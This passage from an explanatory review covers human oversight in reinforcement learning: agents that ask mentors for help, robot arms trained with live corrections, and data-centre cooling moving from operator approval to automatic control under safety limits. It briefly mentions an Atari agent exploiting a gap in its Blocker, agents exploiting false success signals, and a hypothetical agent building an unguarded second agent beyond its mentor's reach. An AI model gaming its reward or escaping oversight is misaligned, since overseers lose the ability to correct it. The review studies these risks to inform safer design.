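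An agent can also ask for help before it acts. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) has the agent ask in the states where its action differs most from the expert's. In safety-critical states, this agent matched the expert more closely than agents trained with two earlier methods, while asking for help less often. It was trained with imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. *UniIntervene* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that are safe but have stopped making progress.

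### What theory can guarantee

An agent that asks fewer questions saves human labour but faces more situations alone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when an agent can stay safe while asking less and less often. In their model, the agent faces a series of $T$ situations and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities.

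They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent is in situation $x$ and uses the mentor's answer from situation $x'$, the loss in safety is at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$, where $L$ is a constant and $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, any agent whose share of questions shrinks to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. For a made-up example along the lines of the proof, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with one safe action out of two, and an answer about one kind reveals nothing about the others. The agent faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 of the kinds. About half its guesses are wrong, which makes 450,000 wrong actions. If each carries a risk of only 1 in 40,000,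 no single mistake looks serious, but the chance of getting through all of them is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

The result changes if the mentor follows a rule that an agent could learn from examples in a setting without danger. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. The agent usually acts on its best guess at the mentor's rule, but it asks for help when the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As $T$ grows, both the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and its total extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

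An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not get anything done. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to reward, in settings where some errors are permanent and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an early disaster counts against the agent for the rest of the run. They prove that both the agent's shortfall in reward and the number of questions it asks the mentor can grow more slowly than time.

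Both bounds grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, this means the agent asks questions on 3% of a million steps when $n=1$, and on 53% when $n=10$. The main Pong agent in the Atari study saw the game as a picture of 42 by 42 pixels. If each pixel counts as a dimension, the figure is 99.6%, so the bound guarantees almost no saving. A more compact description of the game would lower the figure. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. They expect that starting with recorded data would reduce the number of questions.

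Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the agent's own pessimism to decide when it should hand over. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designer makes the agent believe that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. In familiar situations, experience has made that outcome seem very unlikely. In a new situation, the agent can't rule it out, so its estimate of future reward drops, and if the estimate reaches −1, a mentor takes over. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that every reward from now on will be $-L$. Its estimate is then at most

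$$1-(L+1)\,p$$

With $L = 999$, a probability of 1 in 500 is enough to bring in the mentor.

If $L$ is large enough, the agent's own reward-seeking policy will never cause an event that a short computer program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. Each extra bit of program length doubles the $L$ required. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their scheme has an advantage over the Atari one because the mentor only has to know one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe.

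Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. The share of steps they control eventually shrinks to zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the proof would have mentors control about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth.

The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They note that it treats good and bad surprises alike, so it may avoid useful results that no mentor has achieved. It might also build a second agent without the safeguard, and a mentor who takes over the first agent might be unable to stop the second.

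## Robot arms trained with live human corrections

Blocking an agent's dangerous actions doesn't teach it the task. A robot arm learning to push a memory card into a computer may get a reward only when the card is in its slot, and an arm that moves at random may never get it there. A person who takes the controls for a few seconds can show the arm what to do from wherever it has got stuck. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training system built around such corrections, HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), which has become a standard baseline for newer methods.

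### How a training run works

An operator first steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. These examples are used to train a *success classifier*, a network that determines from camera images whether the task is complete. Its output sets the reward, which is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. The classifier is usually correct on more than 95% of test examples, and the researchers collect more examples if it makes mistakes. False successes could be harmful because the agent can learn to exploit them, as the Road Runner agent exploited a gap in its Blocker.

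The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into one data store. A second store collects everything that happens during training.

Next, the robot practises while the operator watches, holding a 3D mouse that can steer the arm. The operator can take over at any moment, several times in one attempt if needed. Corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Between attempts, a script or a person puts the objects back. Unlike in the Atari study, the operator doesn't have to approve every action, because a separate controller keeps contact with objects gentle enough for the arm to explore at random.

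Each training update draws half its data from each store. If the operator has controlled 10% of the steps in the second store, human actions make up 50% + 5% = 55% of an average batch. This is far above the share of 1 in 256 that worked best for Gulcehre and colleagues. Luo and colleagues kept the share fixed, so their experiments don't show whether a smaller one would do as well. But the robot learns from reward on both stores, so it doesn't have to copy the human actions. This corresponds to $\beta = 1$ in the drone formula.

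The operator intervenes often at first, to show the robot how to finish the task from various positions, then less often and more briefly as the robot improves. The intervention rate eventually fell to zero in the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted it. The operator judges when to hold back, without a fixed schedule. Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left it alone, but they base this on experience, not a controlled test.

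### Results on twelve tasks

Luo and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of twelve tasks, and every policy succeeded in all 100 of its tests. Eleven of the policies took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train. The twelfth, for fitting a flexible belt onto two pulleys, took 6 hours.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation / HIL-SERL |
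|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 / 4.2 |
| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 / 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% | Not reported |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 / 3.8 |

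A robot that succeeds 100 times in a row could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which would matter in a factory. But the gap between this method and imitation learning is much too large to be due to chance.

Imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. On ten tasks, Luo and colleagues used HG-DAgger, an imitation method with live corrections, with the same number of attempts and a comparable amount of human correction. On the other two, they used only plain imitation, with 50 demonstrations for Jenga and 200 for flipping. Excluding those two tasks raises the average to 54.2%, so they don't account for much of the gap.

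The speed advantage comes from the discount factor. If the robot makes ten decisions a second and $\gamma = 0.98$, inserting the memory card in 8.3 seconds has a return of $0.98^{83} \approx 0.19$, and doing it in 4.8 seconds has a return of $0.98^{48} \approx 0.38$. Reinforcement learning therefore favours the faster insertion, while imitation training doesn't reward a policy for moving faster than the slow operator it copies.

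To find out why HIL-SERL was more reliable, the researchers mapped the arm's paths during memory-card training. The paths gradually formed a funnel from the scattered starting positions down to the slot. Inside the funnel, small changes to an action came to make a large difference to its estimated value, which suggests that the agent had learned which movements mattered. With HG-DAgger, the paths stayed more spread out. Luo and colleagues think that demonstrations and corrections show the robot a route, and that the robot then learns through practice how to return to that route from nearby positions. This would explain why a small amount of human data can help so much, though they examined only one task in this detail.

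The policies could also recover from some disturbances. When someone forced the gripper open during the dashboard task, the robot picked the part up again. However, the researchers varied the starting positions only modestly and didn't test the robots in unstructured environments. Each new task also requires training from scratch, again with an operator present.

### How much depended on the corrections

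Luo and colleagues repeated three tasks with less human help.

| Human data | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The need for corrections varied by task. Flipping worked perfectly without them, but the robot never succeeded at the dashboard task without them, even with about ten times the usual number of demonstrations. A demonstration shows what a competent person does when things go well, but fitting the dashboard part requires the robot to respond when the pins jam. Live corrections begin when the robot has gone wrong.

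The experiment didn't test corrections without demonstrations, so it isn't clear that both are necessary. It also didn't test an intermediate number of corrections, so the table only compares no corrections with as many as the operator saw fit to make.

Corrections may have taken more human time than the extra demonstrations. At about ten seconds each, 200 demonstrations take roughly 33 minutes, plus time to reset the scene, while an operator who supervises the full memory-card run spends 90 minutes. However, no practical number of demonstrations seems likely to have been enough for the dashboard task.

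HIL-SERL's training process is largely autonomous, as Luo and colleagues say, in the sense that the robot mostly controls itself. But the operator decides when to intervene, so someone has to keep watching even when the intervention rate is close to zero.

### When a correction is impossible or misleading

In the Jenga task, the robot swings a whip to knock one block out of a tower without toppling it. The whip moves too fast for anyone to correct it in mid-swing, and Luo and colleagues judged live corrections impractical and unsuitable. So they recorded 30 demonstrations beforehand and let the robot practise without corrections for 1.25 hours. It learned the task perfectly, whereas a policy that imitated 50 demonstrations succeeded only 8% of the time.

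Luo and colleagues also warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these make the agent overestimate the value of its state and destabilise training.

Suppose the robot tilts the memory card and can recover by itself one time in ten. If the operator takes over after every tilt and finishes the job, every tilt ends in success. An agent that estimates values from these outcomes will value a tilted card at close to 1 instead of 0.1, which gives it little incentive to keep the card straight. HIL-SERL partly avoids this error because its critic estimates what would happen if the robot chose the next action. Early in training, though, the data include few successes by the robot, so the critic has to extrapolate from the operator's.

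The warning against long takeovers comes without an experiment showing how long is too long. Operators made long, infrequent takeovers at the start of training, so the warning is only against continuing them later.

### Who decides when to step in

HIL-SERL's way of sharing control comes from imitation learning. A policy trained only on recordings of a person will eventually make a small error and reach a position the person never visited. There it is likely to make a larger error, and the errors compound. DAgger, a method from 2011, deals with this by letting the learner act and asking an expert for the right action in the states the learner reaches.

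Later variants differ in who decides when the human steps in. In HG-DAgger, a human supervisor watches and decides when to take over, whereas ThriftyDAgger requests help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky. *UniIntervene++*, which reviews these methods, notes that they mainly train the policy to imitate the corrections. This limits the policy to roughly the supervisor's level of skill.

A reinforcement learning method called RLIF also uses the timing of the takeover. The agent receives a negative reward when a person steps in, so it learns to avoid whatever provokes a takeover. The person has to notice that something is going wrong but doesn't need to be good at fixing it, so RLIF should suit tasks that people can judge but not perform well. It would probably suit HIL-SERL's early training less well, because operators there also step in to teach, and RLIF would penalize the robot for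 being in a position that someone wanted to demonstrate from.

None of this frees a human-gated operator from watching. For that, the system has to recognise when the robot needs help.

### A trigger for stalled progress

*UniIntervene* observes that most human takeovers in HIL-SERL help a robot that is safe but not making progress, rather than prevent accidents. It therefore adds a component that detects stalled progress and tries to fix it before a person has to.

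The researchers first trained a network to estimate progress, using recorded successes and failures. In a successful recording, the target value rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and in a failed one it stays at 0. During training, a second network takes the camera images and the robot's proposed action, predicts what will follow, and estimates the value of that result.

A low value is not enough to trigger help, because a robot that is regrasping an object or lining it up often passes through low-value states. The trigger looks at the recent trend instead:

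$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.9^{\,i}\,(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i})$$

Here $V_t$ is the estimated value at step $t$ and $\Delta V$ is its change from one step to the next. The estimated value should rise by at least 0.005 at each of the last eight steps, and recent steps count for more. With the published threshold, the system intervenes when $R_t$ is zero or higher.

Suppose the value is 0.4. If it hasn't moved for eight steps, $R_t$ is about 0.017 and the system steps in. If it has risen by 0.02 at every step, $R_t$ is about −0.05 and the robot carries on. If it rose by 0.02 seven times and then dropped by 0.05, $R_t$ is still about −0.01, so one bad step doesn't set off the alarm. The pace demanded is slow. A successful memory-card insertion that took 42 steps gained about 0.024 per step on average, nearly five times the required rate. (The factor $1-V_t$ should make the system more tolerant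 near the end of a task. At this threshold, it can't do that if the score is exact, because it changes the size of $R_t$ but not its sign. In practice a network predicts $R_t$, with some error.)

When the trigger fires, the system searches a memory of 120 situations per task, or 240 for towel folding, for the one most like the current situation. Each stored situation is paired with a better state that the robot reached later in the same recording. The system sets that state as the goal and hands control to a recovery policy trained to reach such goals. The recovery then becomes training data for the main policy. A person can still take over if the robot does something unsafe or unfamiliar.

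The researchers compared the system with three alternatives on five tasks.

| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 20 demonstrations per task | 54% | None after the demonstrations |
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The competing method in the third row uses camera images to try to detect failures, then recover from them. It reduced human control by more than a quarter, but it also succeeded less often. Its failure predictor was particularly unreliable on the card-insertion task, where a card almost in its slot looks much like one that is fully in.

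Each method had 20 test episodes per task, or 100 in all, so the success rates in the last three rows represent 81, 77 and 88 successes. Differences of four or seven could easily be chance, so the evidence that failure prediction damages the final policy, or that UniIntervene improves it, is weak. The drop in human control is more convincing because it comes from three training runs per task, and UniIntervene had the lowest rate of human control on all five tasks.

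Noticing a stall and recovering from it turned out to be separate problems. In a test on two tasks, the researchers removed the remembered goals but left the trigger alone. The trigger's accuracy did not change, but success fell from 95% to 85% and human control rose from 11.1% to 16.1%. That accuracy was measured against answers generated by applying rules to the value estimates, so a good score shows agreement with those rules, which may differ from what an experienced operator would do.

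The 14.6% also leaves out earlier human work, since the progress estimates and the memory both rely on previous recordings, some of which contain human interventions. The operator also remains responsible for unsafe situations, so halving the time at the controls doesn't necessarily halve the hours they spend in the room.

### Handing the corrections to software

*UniIntervene* fixes its intervention rules before training starts, even though a robot needs different help on its first attempt than on its thousandth. In *UniIntervene++*, from the same laboratory in autumn 2026, the system learns during the robot's training when to help.

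A scheduler repeatedly chooses among three controllers: the robot's own policy, a correction routine that steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, and a program called CodePolicy that carries out a sequence of movements and gripper commands based on where the objects appear to be. The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus one penalty for calling the correction routine or CodePolicy and another for the time taken. This resembles the objective that penalizes human input, except that the penalty here is for automated help.

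If the scheduler rated the program as reliable, it might never let the robot act, and there would then be no evidence that the robot had improved. To prevent this, the system sets aside periods when the robot must work alone. The robot passes if it makes enough progress without straying far from the demonstrated path. Several passes in a row lengthen the periods, and a safety failure shortens them. In HIL-SERL, the operator made this judgment by eye.

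In a ring-moving task, the robot's policy controlled the arm 36% of the time at first and 91% by the end, while its success rate when tested alone rose from zero to 88%. Across five tasks, the average success rate was 89.7%, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL. People controlled 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. In an hour of training, that is about 28 seconds instead of 32 minutes.

But the robot also had help for much of the other 99% of the time. Some kind of assistance, nearly all of it automated, controlled 56% of training steps, about as much as the human operator controlled in HIL-SERL.

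Without CodePolicy or routine human correction, the robot never learned either of the two tasks in a follow-up test. A simpler automated method can also fail. In one attempt with AutoSERL, the gripper closed on nothing. AutoSERL put the arm back on the demonstrated path, and the robot carried its empty gripper to the destination. CodePolicy could reopen the gripper and try again because it contained instructions for the structure of the task. Preparing those instructions is human involvement at the design stage, which the 0.77% doesn't include.

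The two studies' results also differ on how much the original UniIntervene helps. It beat HIL-SERL by seven points in the first and tied with it in the second. The laboratory used the same model of robot arm both times, and three tasks had the same or similar names, but HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5% of steps on the whiteboard-wiping task in one study and 63.1% in the other. UniIntervene's rates for tube insertion and whiteboard wiping are identical in both, which suggests that the researchers reused old figures. If so, the second study compares new HIL-SERL runs with old UniIntervene runs on those tasks, which makes the comparison of human effort less reliable.

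### The same method on other robots

Two further studies tested HIL-SERL against their own methods, and the results change how its perfect scores should be read. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a two-armed robot on a wheeled base and an adapted version of HIL-SERL that makes small adjustments to an existing policy. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a single arm for tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap and routing a cable.

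| Study | Tasks | Tests per task | HIL-SERL success | HG-DAgger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | 12 | 100 | 100% | 54.2% on ten tasks |
| *UniIntervene* | 5 | 20 | 81% | Not tested |
| *UniIntervene++* | 5 | 60 | 83.7% | Not tested |
| Gong and colleagues | 3 | 20 | 42.5% (adapted version) | 6.7% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 5 | 60 | 5.0% | 42.3% |

In the last row even the order is reversed, and imitation with live corrections does far better than HIL-SERL. The results in this column are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, sometimes even when they share a name. In the original study, the memory card had to go all the way in without engaging the latch, while in the *UniIntervene* study it had to latch. Training time may matter too. The ReF-HIL method reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, whereas HIL-SERL's original tasks each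 took at least an hour. Luo, Wang and colleagues adapted HIL-SERL's public code to their robot, and a team that develops a new method may put less effort into tuning the old one. Nobody has run the experiments that would separate these explanations.

Variation between training runs is also unknown. The ReF-HIL study ran its 60 tests per task in three batches of 20 with the same finished policy, so close agreement between batches doesn't show that a second training run would give similar results. Gong and colleagues didn't repeat their training runs from different random starting points either.

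The experiments controlled the human's role unusually well. One trained operator supervised every run without knowing which method the robot was using, and stepped in only when failure was imminent but still avoidable. The operator controlled 15–20% of steps early in training and 0–3% near the end. Because the rule for stepping in stayed the same, the operator intervened less because the robot improved. A falling intervention rate is therefore weak evidence that withdrawing help causes improvement, and none of these robot studies compares tapered help with help that continues at the same level.

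The methods had very different results under this same rule for stepping in. The starting policy succeeded 39.2% of the time. HG-DAgger lowered this to 6.7%, apparently because it learned too narrowly from a small number of corrections. The adapted HIL-SERL raised it to 42.5%, and Gong and colleagues' own method raised it to 75%. Most of their gain came from using separate networks for the wheeled base and the arms, a change unrelated to human involvement that raised success from 50% to 85% on two tasks. The starting policy also required human work, since it was trained on 80 to 200 demonstrations per task, which the 15–20% doesn't include.

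Gong and colleagues then made each correction count for more. They trained the critic to keep this quantity small:

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,Q(s,a_{\text{robot}})-Q(s,a_{\text{human}})}\right)$$

The added loss term is about 0.69 when the critic rates the robot's action and the human's action equally, and 0.13 when it rates the human's action 2 points higher. A takeover therefore counts as a judgment that the person's action was better, but the robot doesn't have to copy the movement exactly. With this addition, success on the two tasks rose from 85% to 92.5%, which is only three more successes in 40 tests (20 per task).

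Luo, Wang and colleagues address the problem that long takeovers caused in HIL-SERL. Their system treats a brief correction differently from a takeover that continues until the task is done. Only the human part of a successful takeover counts as an example of success. The system lowers the value of the robot's last steps before any intervention, up to ten of them, relative to what a policy trained on successful human data would have done. The operator can also mark a situation as beyond rescue, which lowers its value to that of an attempt that never succeeds. The robot can therefore learn from the rescue without learning to value the steps that made it necessary. When the researchers removed the part of the system that uses successful human data and takeovers to adjust values, success at cable routing fell from 95% to 46.7%.

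They also tested how closely the robot should follow its operator. Their system sets a boundary around the actions people have taken and lets the robot choose freely inside it. One variant also penalized the robot for departing from a typical human action. After about 70 minutes of training on cable routing, this variant succeeded 45% of the time and still needed human control for 11.3% of steps. Without the penalty, the robot succeeded 90% of the time and no longer needed human control. Each figure comes from one training run.

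Even the boundary that keeps the robot near human actions can be too tight. On a gear-fitting task, removing it raised success from 95% to 100%, a difference of only three tests in 60, but roughly halved the average length of an attempt. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that when a task needs only local adjustments, the boundary may do little to help the robot explore but can still limit how far it improves, particularly if the corrections are inconsistent.

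## Data-centre cooling: from operator approval to automatic control

Data-centre operators have to keep the cooling running day and night, whereas a robot arm's operator can leave once training ends. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a machine-learning system that recommended cooling settings for people to apply. By 2018 they let the system change the settings itself. Operators no longer approved each action, but they still set the system's limits and could switch it off.

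### Recommendations that people carried out

A large cooling plant has chillers, pumps and cooling towers with adjustable *setpoints*, such as a target water temperature. The machines affect one another, and the best combination of settings changes with the weather and the heat from the servers.

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on recorded sensor readings to predict *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could check its recommendations against operating limits.

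At one live data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Evans and Gao equate this to a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the energy that goes to anything other than computing. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead would reduce total electricity use by only 1.6%, because overhead is 12 units for every 100 units of computing and the cut saves 1.8 units out of 112.

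PUE jumped back up when the researchers turned the recommendations off, which is good evidence that the recommendations caused the drop. But the published graph covers a single day, described as typical, and the text describes the saving as both "up to" 40% and a consistent 40%.

This version hardly counts as reinforcement learning. Its networks learned from old records to make predictions, and Evans and Gao don't describe the system trying actions and learning from the reward.

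### Why the approval step went

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators themselves asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

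The new system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If an operator took two minutes to check and enter each set, this would take 9.6 hours a day at every site. Approving settings less often would save labour, but the plant would run on settings chosen for earlier conditions. *Google reveals AI system taking charge of its data centres* (Young, 2018) quotes Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, as saying that automation meant less overhead for operators and allowed finer adjustments more often.

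*The Evolution of Automation at Google* makes a similar argument about server software. It says that when engineers can define a procedure well, it makes little sense to have a person keep pressing a button to let the system continue. The chapter recommends limiting automation to well-defined areas because it sometimes makes a bad situation worse.

Approval can also block good actions that look wrong. In winter, the cooling system learned to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Gamble and Gao say that some of its methods surprised even the operators, and a cautious person might have rejected them. Neither company account reports how often operators had turned down recommendations, so approval may have blocked few good actions.

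### Limits in place of approval

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI system checks each action against safety limits the operators have defined, and the data centre's local control system checks it again, against its own limits, before carrying it out. The AI system also estimates how uncertain it is about each possible action and discards those in which it has low confidence.

If the system breaks a safety limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also turn off AI control at any time, which returns the site to its older rules. Stepping in is therefore easier for them than for a robot's operator, who has to steer the arm after taking over.

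Under automatic control, people judge the limits on the system's actions rather than each action. A limit is written once and applies to every later action, but it protects only against dangers that somebody thought of. A person approving actions one by one can also object to an action that no limit forbids.

Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range, which Gamble and Gao say gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability. They don't report how many hours operators spent supervising the new system or how often operators switched it off, so the amount of labour saved is unknown.

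### Why the savings don't measure the effect of approval

When direct control began, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% better than the historical baseline, and nine months later it was about 30% better. This rise does not show that taking people out of the loop made the system much better, nor does the higher 2016 figure of 40% show that it made the system worse.

The 2016 figure is a cut in total cooling energy at one site, measured by turning the recommendations on and off. The 2018 figure covers several data centres, uses a different measure and compares performance with an earlier period. Weather, equipment and server load may have changed between the two periods. The narrower operating range would also have reduced savings, whether operators or the automatic system carried out the actions.

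The system's training set also grew over the nine months, from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to this extra data. They may be right, but their graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure, which can rise gradually even when the underlying saving is constant. Suppose savings averaged 12% in the months before direct control and stayed at 36% from its first day. After nine months, the twelve-month average would be (3 × 12 + 9 × 36) / 12 = 30%, even though the system had not improved since that first day.

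Neither account describes a test that isolates the effect of approval. For that, Google would have had to run the same model at the same site with and without approval, perhaps in alternate weeks.

### A better comparison in two commercial buildings

A later experiment used alternating days to test a different question, whether a learning system could beat a good rule-based one. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this work, which was done with Trane, a provider of building-management systems. The two sites were a university chiller plant and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

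The learning system and Trane's controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers ignored the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learning system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are smaller than Google's but more convincing, especially since the team had tuned Trane's controller before the test. The trials ran between warm and cool seasons, and the advantage was smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment has little spare capacity.

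The system took 50 measurements every five minutes and chose 12 settings, with the negative of energy use as its reward. It retrained every day on the latest data. Ten neural networks predicted the result of each candidate action over the next 15 minutes, and the spread of their predictions served as a measure of uncertainty. The system first discarded any action $a$ that failed this test for a limit $u$:

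$$\mu_c(a) + \sigma_c(a) \le u$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average prediction for the limited quantity, such as a water temperature, and $\sigma_c$ is the spread of the predictions. The system normally picked the remaining action with the lowest $\mu_E + \sigma_E$, where $E$ is energy use. An invented example shows the effect.

| Action | Predicted water temperature (limit 45°F) | Predicted power |
|---|---|---|
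| A | 44.5 ± 0.3 | 500 ± 10 kW |
| B | 44.2 ± 1.0 | 470 ± 10 kW |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.2 | 490 ± 30 kW |

Action B has the lowest estimate, but the system discards it because 44.2 + 1.0 is over the limit. It then prefers A, at 510, to C, at 520. On 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it instead explores by favouring uncertain actions that might turn out well. For these decisions it subtracts the spread, which puts C, at 460, ahead of A, at 490. The system can therefore experiment without human approval, but only with actions that have passed the filter.

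The filter relies on accurate predictions, and ten networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Early versions often made predictions that did not depend on the proposed actions at all, because Trane's controller had rarely varied its settings and the records contained little evidence of what would happen if it did. The researchers caught this by checking the networks against a few dozen relationships that cooling experts knew to hold, such as that running too many chillers at low load is wasteful. These checks became the main test of whether to put a new model into use. The team also ended up training only on data collected while the learning system was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from Trane's controller.

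Old records had caused the same problem in a separate Google system. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues controlled fans and water valves on a server floor with a simple model of how the floor responds. Control was cheaper with a model built from three hours of random adjustments, all within a safe range, than with one built from a week of the existing controllers' data.

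### Is it reinforcement learning?

The system in the two buildings fits the definition because it keeps learning from the results of its own actions, although it looks only three decisions ahead.

It is less certain that Google's 2018 system counts as reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao never use the term and describe networks that predict the effects of actions, but Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) call their own core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, counts the buildings study as reinforcement learning but would count the data-centre system only if a public first-hand source showed that it was more than predictive control. That seems a little strict given the similarity reported in the 2022 paper, but outsiders can't inspect the 2018 algorithm. Google's use of the term doesn't settle the question,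 because Lazic and colleagues also call their predictive controller an application of reinforcement learning.

### What the building staff did

The learning system in the two buildings needed no approval for individual actions, but setting it up took a lot of human work. The researchers worked with Trane and the facility managers to define 59 limits on actions and 24 on measured results, such as water temperatures. The system could guarantee that it met the limits on actions by never proposing a forbidden setting, but it could only predict whether the results would stay within their limits.

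Facility managers can easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Some of their limits contradicted one another and left the learning system with no permitted action. Others were too tight. The researchers compared the system's decisions with those of Trane's controller, found that Trane's controller was doing useful things the learning system was forbidden to do, and relaxed the limits with Trane's help. People also wrote the rules for how many chillers to run, so the measured savings came from a mixture of learned and hand-written control.

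The water supply had a limit of 45°F, but the chillers' temperature sensors read 2°F too high compared with the supply's main sensor. The system learned that it could set a chiller to 47°F and still deliver water at 45°F. A person approving settings by eye, or a blanket rule against chiller settings above 45°F, might have blocked this.

The staff also controlled when the learning system ran. Trane's controller ran by default, and the learning system could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to Trane's controller automatically if the learning system broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to find a permitted action. The researchers and Trane could each stop the learning system by hand if its recommendations worried them, after which someone at Trane had to flip the switch again to restart it.

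### Widening control in steps

In a more recent trial, people decided how much equipment the system could control. For *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested their method in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. Their policy sent fan speeds and valve openings straight to the air-cooling units, and they describe no approval of individual actions. The data centre's operator at first let the policy control only four of the 10 or 11 units in each room, then six, and finally all of them.

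The policy learned from 15 to 20 months of each room's records, without acting on the real equipment during training. Its training balanced estimated value against imitation, as $\beta$ did for the drones, but here the policy imitated the existing controllers.

| Units under the policy's control | Improvement in room A | Improvement in room B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
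| All | 21% | 20% |

These percentages are reductions in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers'. In room A, the largest reduction equals about 1% of the servers' energy use. Zhan and colleagues report no breaches of the temperature limits.

The operator's caution seems to have reduced the savings, since efficiency improved as the policy controlled more units. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because the comparison with the old controllers comes from May and the tests of all units from autumn. But shorter tests, in which researchers varied the number of units from one to all, showed the same trend. The early restriction did let the operator see the policy work while most of the room still had its old controllers.

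*LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulated test environment for liquid cooling, proposes an even slower handover. After tests in simulation and on a small physical system, the agent would run in "shadow mode" at a real data centre, where the plant would record the settings it chose but not apply them. Operators would compare these settings with the existing controller's, then let the agent control some non-critical equipment under supervision before giving it control of more equipment.

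Nobody has yet carried this plan through, and the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments still lags behind the algorithms. Shadow mode can reveal a setting that alarms an experienced operator, but it can't show whether the operator or the agent was right, because the plant never runs with that setting.

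## Learning a reward from human comparisons

The cooling systems took their reward from measured energy use, but many tasks have no comparable measure. For example, a person can tell a good backflip from a bad one but would struggle to write a formula for the difference or demonstrate a backflip on a one-legged robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on such tasks by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. Researchers later applied the same idea to written answers, and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) became a standard way to train language models.

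### From clips to a reward

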